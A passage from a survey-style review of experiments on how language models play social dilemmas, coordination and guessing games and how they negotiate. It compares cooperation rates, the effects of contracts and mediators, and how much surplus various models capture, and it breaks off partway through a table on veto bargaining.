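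Affonso's April 2026 comparison shows how fast such behavior changes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, when people usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Across generations, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

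These percentages depend heavily on the opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. At those rates, it would cooperate about 49% of the time with opponents who cooperate in half the rounds, and close to its actual overall rate of 71.5% with opponents who cooperate in three rounds out of four. Affonso's nine most advanced models played only scripted strategies, while the other 16 also played one another. The gap between Anthropic's small Haiku models (about 40%) and its larger ones (69% to 72%) may therefore partly reflect differences in their opponents. The opposite trends at OpenAI and Google are more reliable, because they hold among models that faced the same opponents.

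Llama 3.3 behaved so differently in two studies that it is hard to attribute a consistent character to it. In Affonso's games, it cooperated slightly more after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). In Pal and colleagues' game, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Affonso pooled several games and announced the number of rounds, while Pal and colleagues used a single open-ended game. These differences may explain the discrepancy, but neither study isolates the cause.

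In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven evolutionary tournaments to test how well models do against a mix of opponents, which a model's strategy or cooperation rate doesn't show. Six of the tournaments pitted models from OpenAI and Google against ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, starting with two copies of each player. In each of five phases, every player played every other, then the best scorers gained copies and the worst lost them. A strategy that scored 20% above average grew by about 44%, so two copies became three. After each round, a match had a 10%, 25% or, in one tournament, 75% chance of ending.

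The language models almost never died out. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even among hostile players. In one tournament Gemini eliminated OpenAI's model and all but one of its other rivals. A final tournament added Claude 3 Haiku, which was the most forgiving of the three and still did better than OpenAI's model. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so an early accident could have decided a whole tournament. But Affonso's data match their results for the two main models, with GPT-4o Mini at 50.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 28.5%, though the next generation of models reversed that order.

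*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* tested models against 240 classic strategies and found that the models did as well as the best strategies, and sometimes better. When opponents changed strategy partway through, the models adjusted within a few rounds, as quickly as people or faster, according to the abstract. But researchers have written a lot about this game and its classic strategies, so some of the models' success may come from recalling that writing.

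### Public goods and shared risks

A player in a two-player game can punish a defector by defecting back, but in a larger group this hurts everyone. The standard example is the public goods game. Suppose each of four players has one coin and may put it into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. Each coin put in returns half a coin to its owner, so keeping it always pays better. But if everyone contributes, each player ends up with two coins instead of one.

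Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) and Li and Shirado (2025) found that reasoning models free-ride in such games more than ordinary models do. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies as evidence that training models to reason is making them less cooperative, though its own experiments complicate that conclusion.

Huynh and colleagues added a risk of losing everything. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, everyone loses everything with probability p. Players who each contribute an equal share of the target, 20 units, are certain to keep the other 20, while if nobody contributes, each player keeps (1 − p) × 40 units on average. That average is 36 units at a risk of 10% and 4 at 90%. At p = 0.5 it is 20, the same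 as when everyone contributes an equal share.

The study, from October 2026, used five fairly cheap models of the kind a company might deploy in large numbers. When each model played with copies of itself, four of the five contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target at a risk of 90% and none did at 10%. Four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero and a contribution could not benefit anyone.

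The researchers then removed moral-sounding wording such as "climate account" and "disaster", which made little difference to most of the models. Adding a statement that only the player's own cash mattered did make a difference. The table shows the average contribution per player, out of 40 units.

| | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
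|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| *Best for the group on average* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna came near the pattern in the bottom row. A very cautious player might reasonably pay the full share at a risk of 10%, so the Claude and Gemini figures in that column aren't clear mistakes. But when asked separately which choice paid more on average at each level of risk, both models mostly answered correctly, and then contributed the same amount anyway.

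A group of cooperators can also fall a few units short of its target. Qwen typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so a group of six playing this way would reach 108 units when it needs 120. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but when a Qwen player replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a simpler form of GovSim's problem, a stock that regrows. For example, four crews might fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. A restrained crew takes 12.5 tonnes and a greedy one takes 25. If all four are restrained, the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If one is greedy, 37.5 tonnes remain and grow back to about 84. If all four are greedy, they empty the lake in the first round and catch nothing in the other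 19.

Willis and colleagues asked three small models for strategies rather than individual moves, on behalf of either a selfish user or a public-spirited one. The same model then turned each strategy into a program, producing 9,216 programs that the researchers could run in groups of up to 256. In the public goods game, the public-spirited programs cooperated 39% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, and the selfish ones 8% to 14%.

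They then simulated users who copy the model and attitude of others who earn more. In groups of four, the fishery reached 91% of the best possible total. In groups of 64, selfish programs took over, and the fishery reached 15% and the public goods game only 4%. The programs saw how many others had cooperated but not which ones, so they could not single out defectors. Users also had no loyalty to a product and could switch freely, which probably speeds up the shift to selfish programs. In this simulation, selfish programs could take over without anyone building a greedy model, because users copied the instructions that earned more.

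### Coordination

In Akata and colleagues' version of Battle of the Sexes, a player gets 10 points when both choose its favourite option, 7 when both choose the other player's favourite, and nothing otherwise. People who play repeatedly often alternate between the two favourites, so the researchers wrote an opponent that did the same, starting with GPT-4's favourite.

GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round, so it matched its opponent in only half of them. It earned 50 points over ten rounds and could have earned 85 by following the opponent's pattern. This is a clearer failure than its persistent retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma, which raised its score. GPT-4 could predict the opponent's moves but apparently didn't use those predictions when choosing, since it coordinated better when the prompt made it state a prediction first.

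Evidence on newer models is thinner. Affonso reports that all 25 models he tested had coordination rates between 62% and 85%, and treats this as a sign that models have converged on competent play. But one of the six games in that category is matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so a high rate of matching is a success for only one of them. Averages over such different games also can't show whether a model has learned to take turns.

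Tewolde and colleagues included a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing and would have done better hunting a hare. The game has one equilibrium in which both hunt the stag and another in which both hunt hares. GPT-5.2, a reasoning model from late 2025, regularly failed to find the better equilibrium. This result and Huynh's groups with a single Qwen player suggest that agents can lose a good deal of value through poor coordination even when none of them is greedy.

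### Guessing what others will guess

In one guessing game, several people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 0.8 times the average wins. Players who give no thought to the others might pick anything, and their guesses average 50. A player who expects that average should pick 0.8 × 50 = 40. One who expects everyone else to pick 40 should pick 32, and one who expects 32 should pick 25.6. Economists call these players level 0, level 1, level 2 and level 3, and a level-k player picks 50 × 0.8ᵏ. As k increases, the picks approach 0, which is the game's only equilibrium.

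A related model, the cognitive hierarchy, assumes that each player expects the others to be a mix of all the lower levels. If a player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, the expected average is 44 and the best guess is about 35. Researchers can use either model to estimate, from a set of guesses, how many steps ahead a player is thinking.

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) did this with three standard models and three early reasoning models. It used the more common fraction of two thirds, which gives guesses of 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for the first three levels, and collected 100 answers from each model. The reasoning models thought at least one to two levels further ahead on average. OpenAI's o1 went furthest, followed closely by Claude 4 Sonnet in thinking mode, and both went further than people usually do. Across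 this and two other games, the standard models generally did worse than people.

All six models had answered questions about the rules correctly, and they picked a suitable number when told what the others would choose. The standard models were poor at predicting the others' choices when not told, but they could improve with experience. In a ten-round version, where each model played with copies of itself and saw the average after every round, the standard models also moved to deeper levels, though more slowly.

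Reasoning at a deeper level doesn't always produce a better guess. According to Affonso, people's first guesses in this game average around 37, so the winning number among people would be about 25. A level-2 player would come close by guessing 22.2, while a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would almost certainly lose. A good player reasons one step further than the actual opponents. A very deep reasoner should therefore guess lower against copies of itself than against people, and a level estimate alone doesn't show whether a model can tell these two situations apart.

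Kader and Lee expect the gap between reasoning and standard models to narrow, because newer standard models learn partly from text written by reasoning models. This matters for any comparison of the two, including in social dilemmas.

### Changing the game so that cooperation pays

Most of the studies so far ask how cooperative a model is. CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, asks what it would take to get self-interested agents to cooperate. It has four dilemmas, each played once:

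- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Both get 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep a unit or contribute it. The pot grows by half, so a contributor gets half a unit back.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 if both cooperate. If only the investor does, the investor gets 0 and the other player 20.
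- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If they agree, both receive it. Otherwise both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other.

In the traveler's dilemma, if the other player names $5, naming $4 is better than naming $5. But then $3 is a better reply to $4, and $2 is a better reply to $3. As in the guessing game, repeating this reasoning lowers the players' choices until they each get $2, when they could each have had $5.

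The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. Each had instructions to maximize its own points. With no further rules, all except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o, by far the oldest, cooperated about half the time, though in the public goods game it kept its unit in about 80% of cases.

The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. With repetition, the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round. With reputation, each player gets a new partner every round and a record of what that partner did before. One version of the record covers only the partner's own games, and another also covers the earlier games of the people the partner played.

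Mediation lets players hand their decision to a neutral third party whose rules everybody knows. In a prisoner's dilemma between Ann and Ben, the mediator might cooperate on behalf of both if both delegate, but defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Ann then never does worse by delegating than by defecting herself. If Ben delegates, she gets 2 by delegating too and only 1 by defecting. If Ben defects on his own, she gets 1 either way.

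A contract changes the payoffs directly. If anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points, a lone defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Whatever Ben does, Ann now gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the dilemma is gone.

In theory, all these mechanisms can support full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if everybody prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, players can get that outcome's payoffs in an equilibrium of the game with the mechanism added. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round. The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria, and everyone defecting forever is still one.

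In practice, the mechanisms differed widely. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earn more gradually replace the others.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not calculated |
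| Reputation, partner's own games | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Each model proposed its own mediator or contract, and all of them voted on which to use. One good proposal was often enough, since the other models usually recognized it and signed up. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing the unit at least as good for a player as keeping it, whatever the others did. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest. This is largely why mediation trails contracts in the middle column, and the gap closes once selection removes such players.

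Reputation also failed, because a good record did not earn a player better treatment. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against anyone who had just defected. Giving them a fuller history made things slightly worse. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that it may have been too much for the models to use well, and people, too, tend to judge by simple records. This is discouraging for agents that trade with a stream of strangers, because online markets rely mostly on reputation.

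A contract works only if someone can enforce it and one party can transfer payoffs to another, and a mediator works only if everybody trusts it. CoopEval assumes these conditions hold. Repetition needs no outside authority, which makes its 99% after selection the most impressive figure in the table. That result seems to contradict Willis and colleagues, who found that play in repeated games became more selfish under selection. But CoopEval's groups have two or three players who can see what each of the others did, while the collapse in Willis's games was worst in anonymous groups of 64.

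### Greedier models, or more obedient ones?

There are two competing explanations for the low cooperation rates of some recent models. One is that stronger reasoning itself makes models less cooperative, because longer reasoning leads them to the argument for defecting. The 2025 free-riding studies support this, as does the long decline in cooperation among OpenAI's small models.

CoopEval has the most direct evidence against the claim that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Gemini 3 Flash defected in the one-shot dilemmas with reasoning on or off, and so did the small Qwen model, which isn't a reasoning model. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that all recent models have learned to defect from reasoning text in their training data. If so, a weaker version of the claim could still hold, but it would not explain why Google's models became more cooperative over the same period, or why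 Affonso found that the developer's identity predicted cooperation better than reasoning ability did.

The other explanation is that stronger models follow the incentives they are given. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the right answer for a model told to maximize its own points, so the experiment can't show whether a model that defects is greedy or just following instructions. The same models cooperated once a contract or a mediator made cooperation in their interest, and they mostly cited their own payoff as the reason. GPT-5's play in Pal's ten-round games also fits this explanation, since it cooperated while the other player could still retaliate and defected once retaliation was impossible.

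This second explanation is better, but it assumes the models calculate more than they do. Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to a prompt that already said the reward was the total number of points, so the incentives did not change. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o nevertheless switched from conditional cooperation to defecting almost always. In a game with no announced end, defecting this often is a poor way to maximize points against anyone who retaliates. The models appear to have taken the sentence as a request to play selfishly, and to have defected because selfish players are expected to.

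Huynh's results look similar. When the prompt stated the goal, most models stopped contributing to a pool that faced no risk, but only one of the five adjusted its contributions to the size of the risk. In CoopEval, reputation offered much the same incentive to cooperate as repetition did but had far less effect. Models seem to respond strongly to the goal stated in the prompt and much less reliably to the payoffs.

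A direct test would run the same model with reasoning on and off, in one-shot and repeated games, and with instructions to pursue its own points, the group's points or no stated goal. None of these studies does all of that, and Huynh and colleagues note that they never tried a group goal. Until then, a low cooperation rate from an experiment that told the model to play selfishly is weak evidence about what it would do without that instruction. It may be better evidence about deployed agents, whose users will mostly ask them to get a good deal.

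## Bargaining and negotiation

An agent negotiating for a user can get a better deal in two ways. It can find an agreement that increases the surplus, which is the total gain to both sides compared with having no agreement, or it can push for a larger share of the existing surplus. Increasing the surplus can benefit both sides, while only taking a larger share benefits the user at the other side's expense. Many studies report a single score that combines the two, so it takes some work to find out which of them more capable models are better at.

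### One price or several issues

Bargaining over one price is the simplest case. Suppose an item costs a seller $40 and is worth $70 to a buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and the total surplus is always $30. At $45 the seller gains $5 and the buyer $25, and at $65 these gains are reversed. If they are certain to trade, every extra dollar one side gains comes from the other. The whole game isn't zero-sum, because both miss out on a gain if they fail to agree.

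The usual standard for a reasonable price is the Nash bargaining solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. If the seller will accept no less than 40 and the buyer will pay no more than 70, that product at a price p is (p − 40)(70 − p). It peaks at 225 when the price is 55, which gives each side a gain of 15. If the seller already has another offer of 50, the seller's gain from this sale shrinks to p − 50 and the solution rises to 60. The buyer then gains 5 less, even though the item's value to them hasn't changed. This is why negotiators like to mention other offers, whether or not they are real.

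When a negotiation covers several issues, the size of the surplus depends on the deal. Suppose Ann and Ben have to divide the use of a car and a workshop. Ann values the car at 8 and the workshop at 2, and Ben values them the other way round. If they share both equally, each gets 5. If Ann takes the car and Ben takes the workshop, each gets 8. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. The equal split is not Pareto-efficient, but it looks fair and both might accept it, losing more than a third of the possible surplus. In price bargaining, the parties can lose surplus only by failing to agree or by taking too long.

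Private information makes both kinds of negotiation harder. Suppose the seller with a cost of 40 knows only that the buyer's value is either 50 or 70, with equal probability, and can make one final offer. Asking for 50 always produces a sale and earns 10. Asking for 70 earns 30 but produces a sale only when the buyer's value is 70, so it earns 15 on average. The seller therefore does better by asking for 70, but this reduces the average combined surplus of buyer and seller from 20 to 15.

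Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can generally secure every worthwhile trade when both sides' values are private, taking part is voluntary and no outsider puts in money, so a missed deal isn't always a mistake. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites this theorem as context for the gains that even its best models left unrealized.

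### The studies behind the surveys

The surveys' coverage of negotiation, like their coverage of social dilemmas, draws mostly on studies from 2023 and 2024. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built the NegotiationArena platform and ran GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude 2 through three games, with 60 negotiations for each ordered pair of models. In the price game, the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer's value was 60, and neither knew the other's number. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying 41 on average and so keeping 19 of the 20 points of surplus. As sellers, all the models got similar prices.

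In their exchange game, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other starts with the reverse, and each has to maximize its total resources. If a unit of X counts as much as a unit of Y, the players have 60 units between them whatever they trade, so the game is constant-sum even though it looks like trading across issues. GPT-4 nevertheless offered 10 X for 3 Y and gave diversifying its portfolio as the reason. It had learned the idea that trade benefits both sides and applied it to a game where that isn't true.

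Bianchi and colleagues also instructed GPT-4 to adopt different personalities. Faking desperation raised its payoff by 20% against an ordinary copy of GPT-4. A copy told to be cunning and insulting did better than its opponent in 82% of the ultimatum games that had a winner, a figure that excludes collapsed negotiations. But on average it earned about as much as a polite copy, because more of its negotiations collapsed.

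Another early study, *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), compared models' price bargaining with what theory predicts for fully rational players. The models traded often and at prices near the theoretical ones. In two other early studies, Davidson and colleagues had pairs of models negotiate over several issues, and Xia and colleagues had models haggle over products with real Amazon price histories. Bergemann and colleagues summarize these two studies as showing that the models often accepted offers worse than an available alternative, lost track of their goals between rounds and gave in to pressure tactics against their own interest.

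Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) extended negotiation from two parties to six, adapting a classroom exercise about a construction project with five open issues and 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total it needs. After 24 rounds of discussion, a lead party proposes the final deal. The deal passes if at least five of the six parties reach their minimum, including the leader and one other party with a veto. In the basic game, 55 of the 720 deals pass and only 12 satisfy everybody, so a deal chosen at random would pass about 8% of the time. GPT-4's final proposal passed 81% of the time and satisfied all six parties 33% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 20% and 8%.

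*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 14 other or newer models. Two small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 passed 95% and 90% of the time and satisfied everybody in 55% and 65% of games, well above GPT-4. This suggests that stronger reasoning helps a group find deals that satisfy everybody.

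Comparisons between models are shakier. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a passing deal.

| | GPT-4 (original study) | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 81 | 55 | 80 | 85 | 63 |
| Game 1 | 65 | 35 | 25 | 80 | 79 |
| Game 2 | 70 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 68 |
| Game 3 | 86 | 55 | 0 | 80 | 83 |

Mistral-Small nearly matched GPT-4 in the basic game and never succeeded in game 3. Twenty games per cell leave a margin of error of some 20 points either way, but a fall from 80% to zero is no accident. The simple rule in the last column involves no conversation at all. Each party in turn takes the latest proposal and changes one issue after another in its own favor, in random order, until it reaches its minimum. This beat GPT-4o mini in every game. (The GPT-4 figures may also be a little flattering, since the original code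 lowered the leader's minimum by 10 points.)

A passing deal may be very lopsided, because the score counts how many parties reach their minimum, not how far they exceed it. When every party was instructed to be greedy, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 26% and Qwen's from 85% to 15%. A single greedy party without a veto raised the newer models' success rates, Qwen's to 95% and GPT-4o mini's from 55% to 80%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties may have conceded earlier.

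### When nearly every negotiation ends in a deal

Recent models almost always close a deal when one is possible, so counting deals no longer distinguishes good negotiators from poor ones. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, a benchmark in which 13 models haggle over a price with the same opponent. The opponent is a program with a secret price limit, some degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. A language model puts the program's moves into words but can't change them. Each model completes 1,800 negotiations, and in a third of them no price suits both sides.

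Twelve of the 13 models reached a deal in at least 95% of the cases where some price was acceptable to both sides, and almost never when no such price existed. But the average portion of the surplus they captured ranged from 52% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. Doubao closed slightly more deals than Claude, so the whole difference comes from its smaller share per deal. GPT-4o-mini, by far the oldest model, reached a deal about half the time and captured 19% of the surplus. A program that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer captured 39%.

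Nearly every negotiation in TERMS-Bench ends in a deal, so the benchmark almost entirely measures how large a share a model can take. Newer models from the same company didn't always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 took 66%, slightly less than its predecessor, while GPT-5.5 took 61%, up from 53% for GPT-5.4.

Bergemann and colleagues had five models from 2024 and 2025 bargain with each other over 600 product listings. The models played in every pairing and in both roles, for a total of 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds. They made offers through a channel separate from the conversation, so there was no need to guess whether a price in a message was a real offer. In 400 of the listings, the buyer's maximum price was above the seller's minimum, and in the other 200 no deal could benefit both.

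OpenAI's o3 took the largest share of the surplus both as a buyer (47%) and as a seller (77%), and closed the most deals in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then lowered its price faster. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer. It conceded quickly and took 24% of the surplus, yet closed only 86% of its possible deals, against 98% for o3.

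Little of o3's advantage over Flash as a buyer was new surplus. If failed negotiations count as zero, o3 earned 46% of the available surplus and Flash earned 21%. Flash would have earned about 24% if it had closed deals as often as o3 while keeping its usual share of each deal. Only about 3 of the 25 points between them therefore come from deals that Flash failed to make. The rest is money that o3 kept and Flash left with the seller.

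In listings where the item was worth less to the buyer than it cost the seller, o3's skill destroyed value. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, while o3 almost never broke its own limit. In any such sale, the seller loses more than the buyer gains.

The prompt included expert advice on opening high and conceding slowly, so the tournament partly measured how well each model follows advice. Bergemann and colleagues found a similar tension between share and agreement when they trained two small Qwen models. Training on examples of bargaining roughly doubled the models' share, but they closed fewer deals. Further training that rewarded outcomes restored the number of deals but eroded the gain in share.

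### Knowing what the other side wants

Price bargaining leaves little room to enlarge the surplus, so games with several goods or issues are a better test of that ability. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which three players start with ten chips of each color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for each of the other colors. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, moving it from the first to the second creates 70 cents of surplus, and green chips can serve as payment. The players take turns making proposals, nine in all.

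The researchers ran 144 games with 216 people, then repeated them with groups of players run by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro (both from 2024) or a program written for the game. In the three-color version, GPT-4o groups captured 62% of the largest possible surplus and human groups captured 59%. Across the versions, Gemini groups captured 42% to 45% and groups run by the program captured 74% to 80%.

People mostly offered about as many chips as they requested. The language models offered more than they requested, sometimes five chips for one, and other copies mostly accepted. Some of these offers would have left the proposer worse off. The program never proposed or accepted a trade at a loss, and many of its proposals were rejected, yet its groups gained the most. A trade that benefits both sides always adds to the total gain, whereas a generous one may move chips to someone who values them less.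 Since the groups never mixed, the study can't show how much the models would have lost by being generous to people or to the program.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models miss good trades because they don't know what the other side wants. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, warranty and color. Each side had random private weights on the terms. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The main model was Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the work with DeepSeek-R1. Each condition had 100 trials. In the table, 0 is a side's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract.

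| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller. The sellers gave the buyer the preferred interior or car model for nearly the same price (within $1,000) as when the buyer gave way. A car dealer who learned that a customer cared most about a luxury interior would normally charge for it. By the middle of the negotiation, the language models' written reasoning mostly named the other side's priorities correctly, so they hadn't overlooked the information. The final price followed the first price mentioned much more closely than it followed either side's priorities.

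The gain in the total column may be smaller than it looks. The averages appear to cover only completed deals, and more negotiations failed when only the seller was informed. If failures count as zero, the total in that condition is about 0.87, below the 0.95 with no information. When both sides were informed, it is about 0.99, still a small improvement. Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents write down something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Informed agents failed to agree 20% of the time, up from 13%, and their deals were no more efficient.

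The TERMS-Bench results are similar, with one qualification. Every model took a smaller share when the opponent's messages contained useful hints about the opponent's stance than when they didn't. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the exact probabilities of the opponent's possible limits and attitudes, recalculated each round. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and a near-ideal strategy. But when they told the same model the opponent's actual limit, urgency and stance, the gap disappeared. Opus 4.7 could use plain facts about the opponent and had trouble only with probabilities. Cosentino's sellers failed even with fairly plain facts, perhaps because ten terms are harder to trade off than one price, or because the models were older and weaker.

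### A larger surplus, a larger share or both

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of the effect of capability. The researchers ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and groups of up to ten agents. The agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided jointly which projects to pay for. The researchers measured capability mainly by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbot answers they prefer.

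More capable models raised the joint surplus but also took more from weaker partners, and the shift from fair to exploitative play happens within the range of current models. The weaker side can end up worse off even when the total grows. For example, if a better opponent raises the surplus from 10 to 12 but cuts the weaker side's share from 50% to 35%, the weaker side's payoff drops from 5 to 4.2. Giving models more room to reason didn't reliably improve their results, so the rating reflects more than time to think.

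It is less clear how the type of game matters. An earlier version of the work, a Princeton thesis also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), measured fairness against the Nash bargaining solution in the first two games, which include the treaty game, and found the clearest exploitation there. The later paper, however, reports that treaty bargaining is more robust to gaps in capability than the other two games.

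Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, separate the size of the surplus from how it is divided. A buyer who knows the strength of demand negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller who doesn't. The quantity determines the size of the surplus, and the payment divides it. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 such negotiations. The companies' strongest models captured 98.9% of the largest possible surplus, and the weakest tier captured 91.0%. The weakest tier also accepted contracts that lost one party money in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest models never did.

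The division of the surplus depended more on which company made the model than on how capable it was. When models from the same company played each other, the buyer got 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Against other companies' best models, Google's best model kept 48% as the seller, while Qwen's kept 27% despite being highly capable. Within a company's family of models, the stronger model usually got more. Capability seems to raise a model's share when other things are equal, but a bias toward the buyer or the seller can easily cancel that advantage.

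These biases also don't consistently favor one role. Models did better as buyers in NegotiationArena and in Cosentino's study, but as sellers in Bergemann's. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the sellers' advantage to naming the first price, but the sellers in NegotiationArena also moved first and did badly.

In trials closer to real use, stronger agents tend to do better. Liang and Xu describe Project Deal, a marketplace where Claude agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used cases from a business school's negotiation course, and GPT-5 matched or beat students who had trained for a semester. The strategy in an agent's prompt was also a central influence on how negotiations went in a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025). In that competition,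 286 people wrote prompts for agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations.

An agent with a high average share can still do badly against a particular opponent. To look for such weaknesses, *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of negotiator as a game in itself, as if two companies were each picking an agent to send. It uses simulated negotiations to estimate how every agent does against every other, then looks for equilibria in the companies' choices. The agents include nine language model variants, some trained or hand-written programs, and a rigid strategy called Tough.

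OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best balance of total gain and fairness and the lowest exploitability (how much a best-responding opponent could gain against them). Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models of the time. A test like this can only reveal weaknesses that one of its entrants exploits, so a low exploitability score is weaker evidence than a high one. GPT-4o's good result is also surprising given that it tended to give chips away in Qian's game, where it played only copies of itself.

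Together, the studies suggest that better models increase the surplus mainly by avoiding failed or losing deals and by finding terms that suit everybody. Plain price bargaining leaves little room for such improvements, so most of what a better model gains there comes from the other side's share. Those gains cancel out if both sides upgrade. A company could therefore have good reason to pay for a stronger negotiator even where the economy as a whole would gain very little.

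### Vetoes, binding promises and threats

The surveys give less coverage to bargaining among more than two parties, binding agreements, threats and repeated dealings. In a group, a deal can be good for most members but bad for one, and the voting rule determines whether that member can block it. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of one model represent three groups. One representative asked for a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. If the offer failed, everyone got a fallback payoff. The table shows one of the games, in which every representative could veto the offer.

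| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

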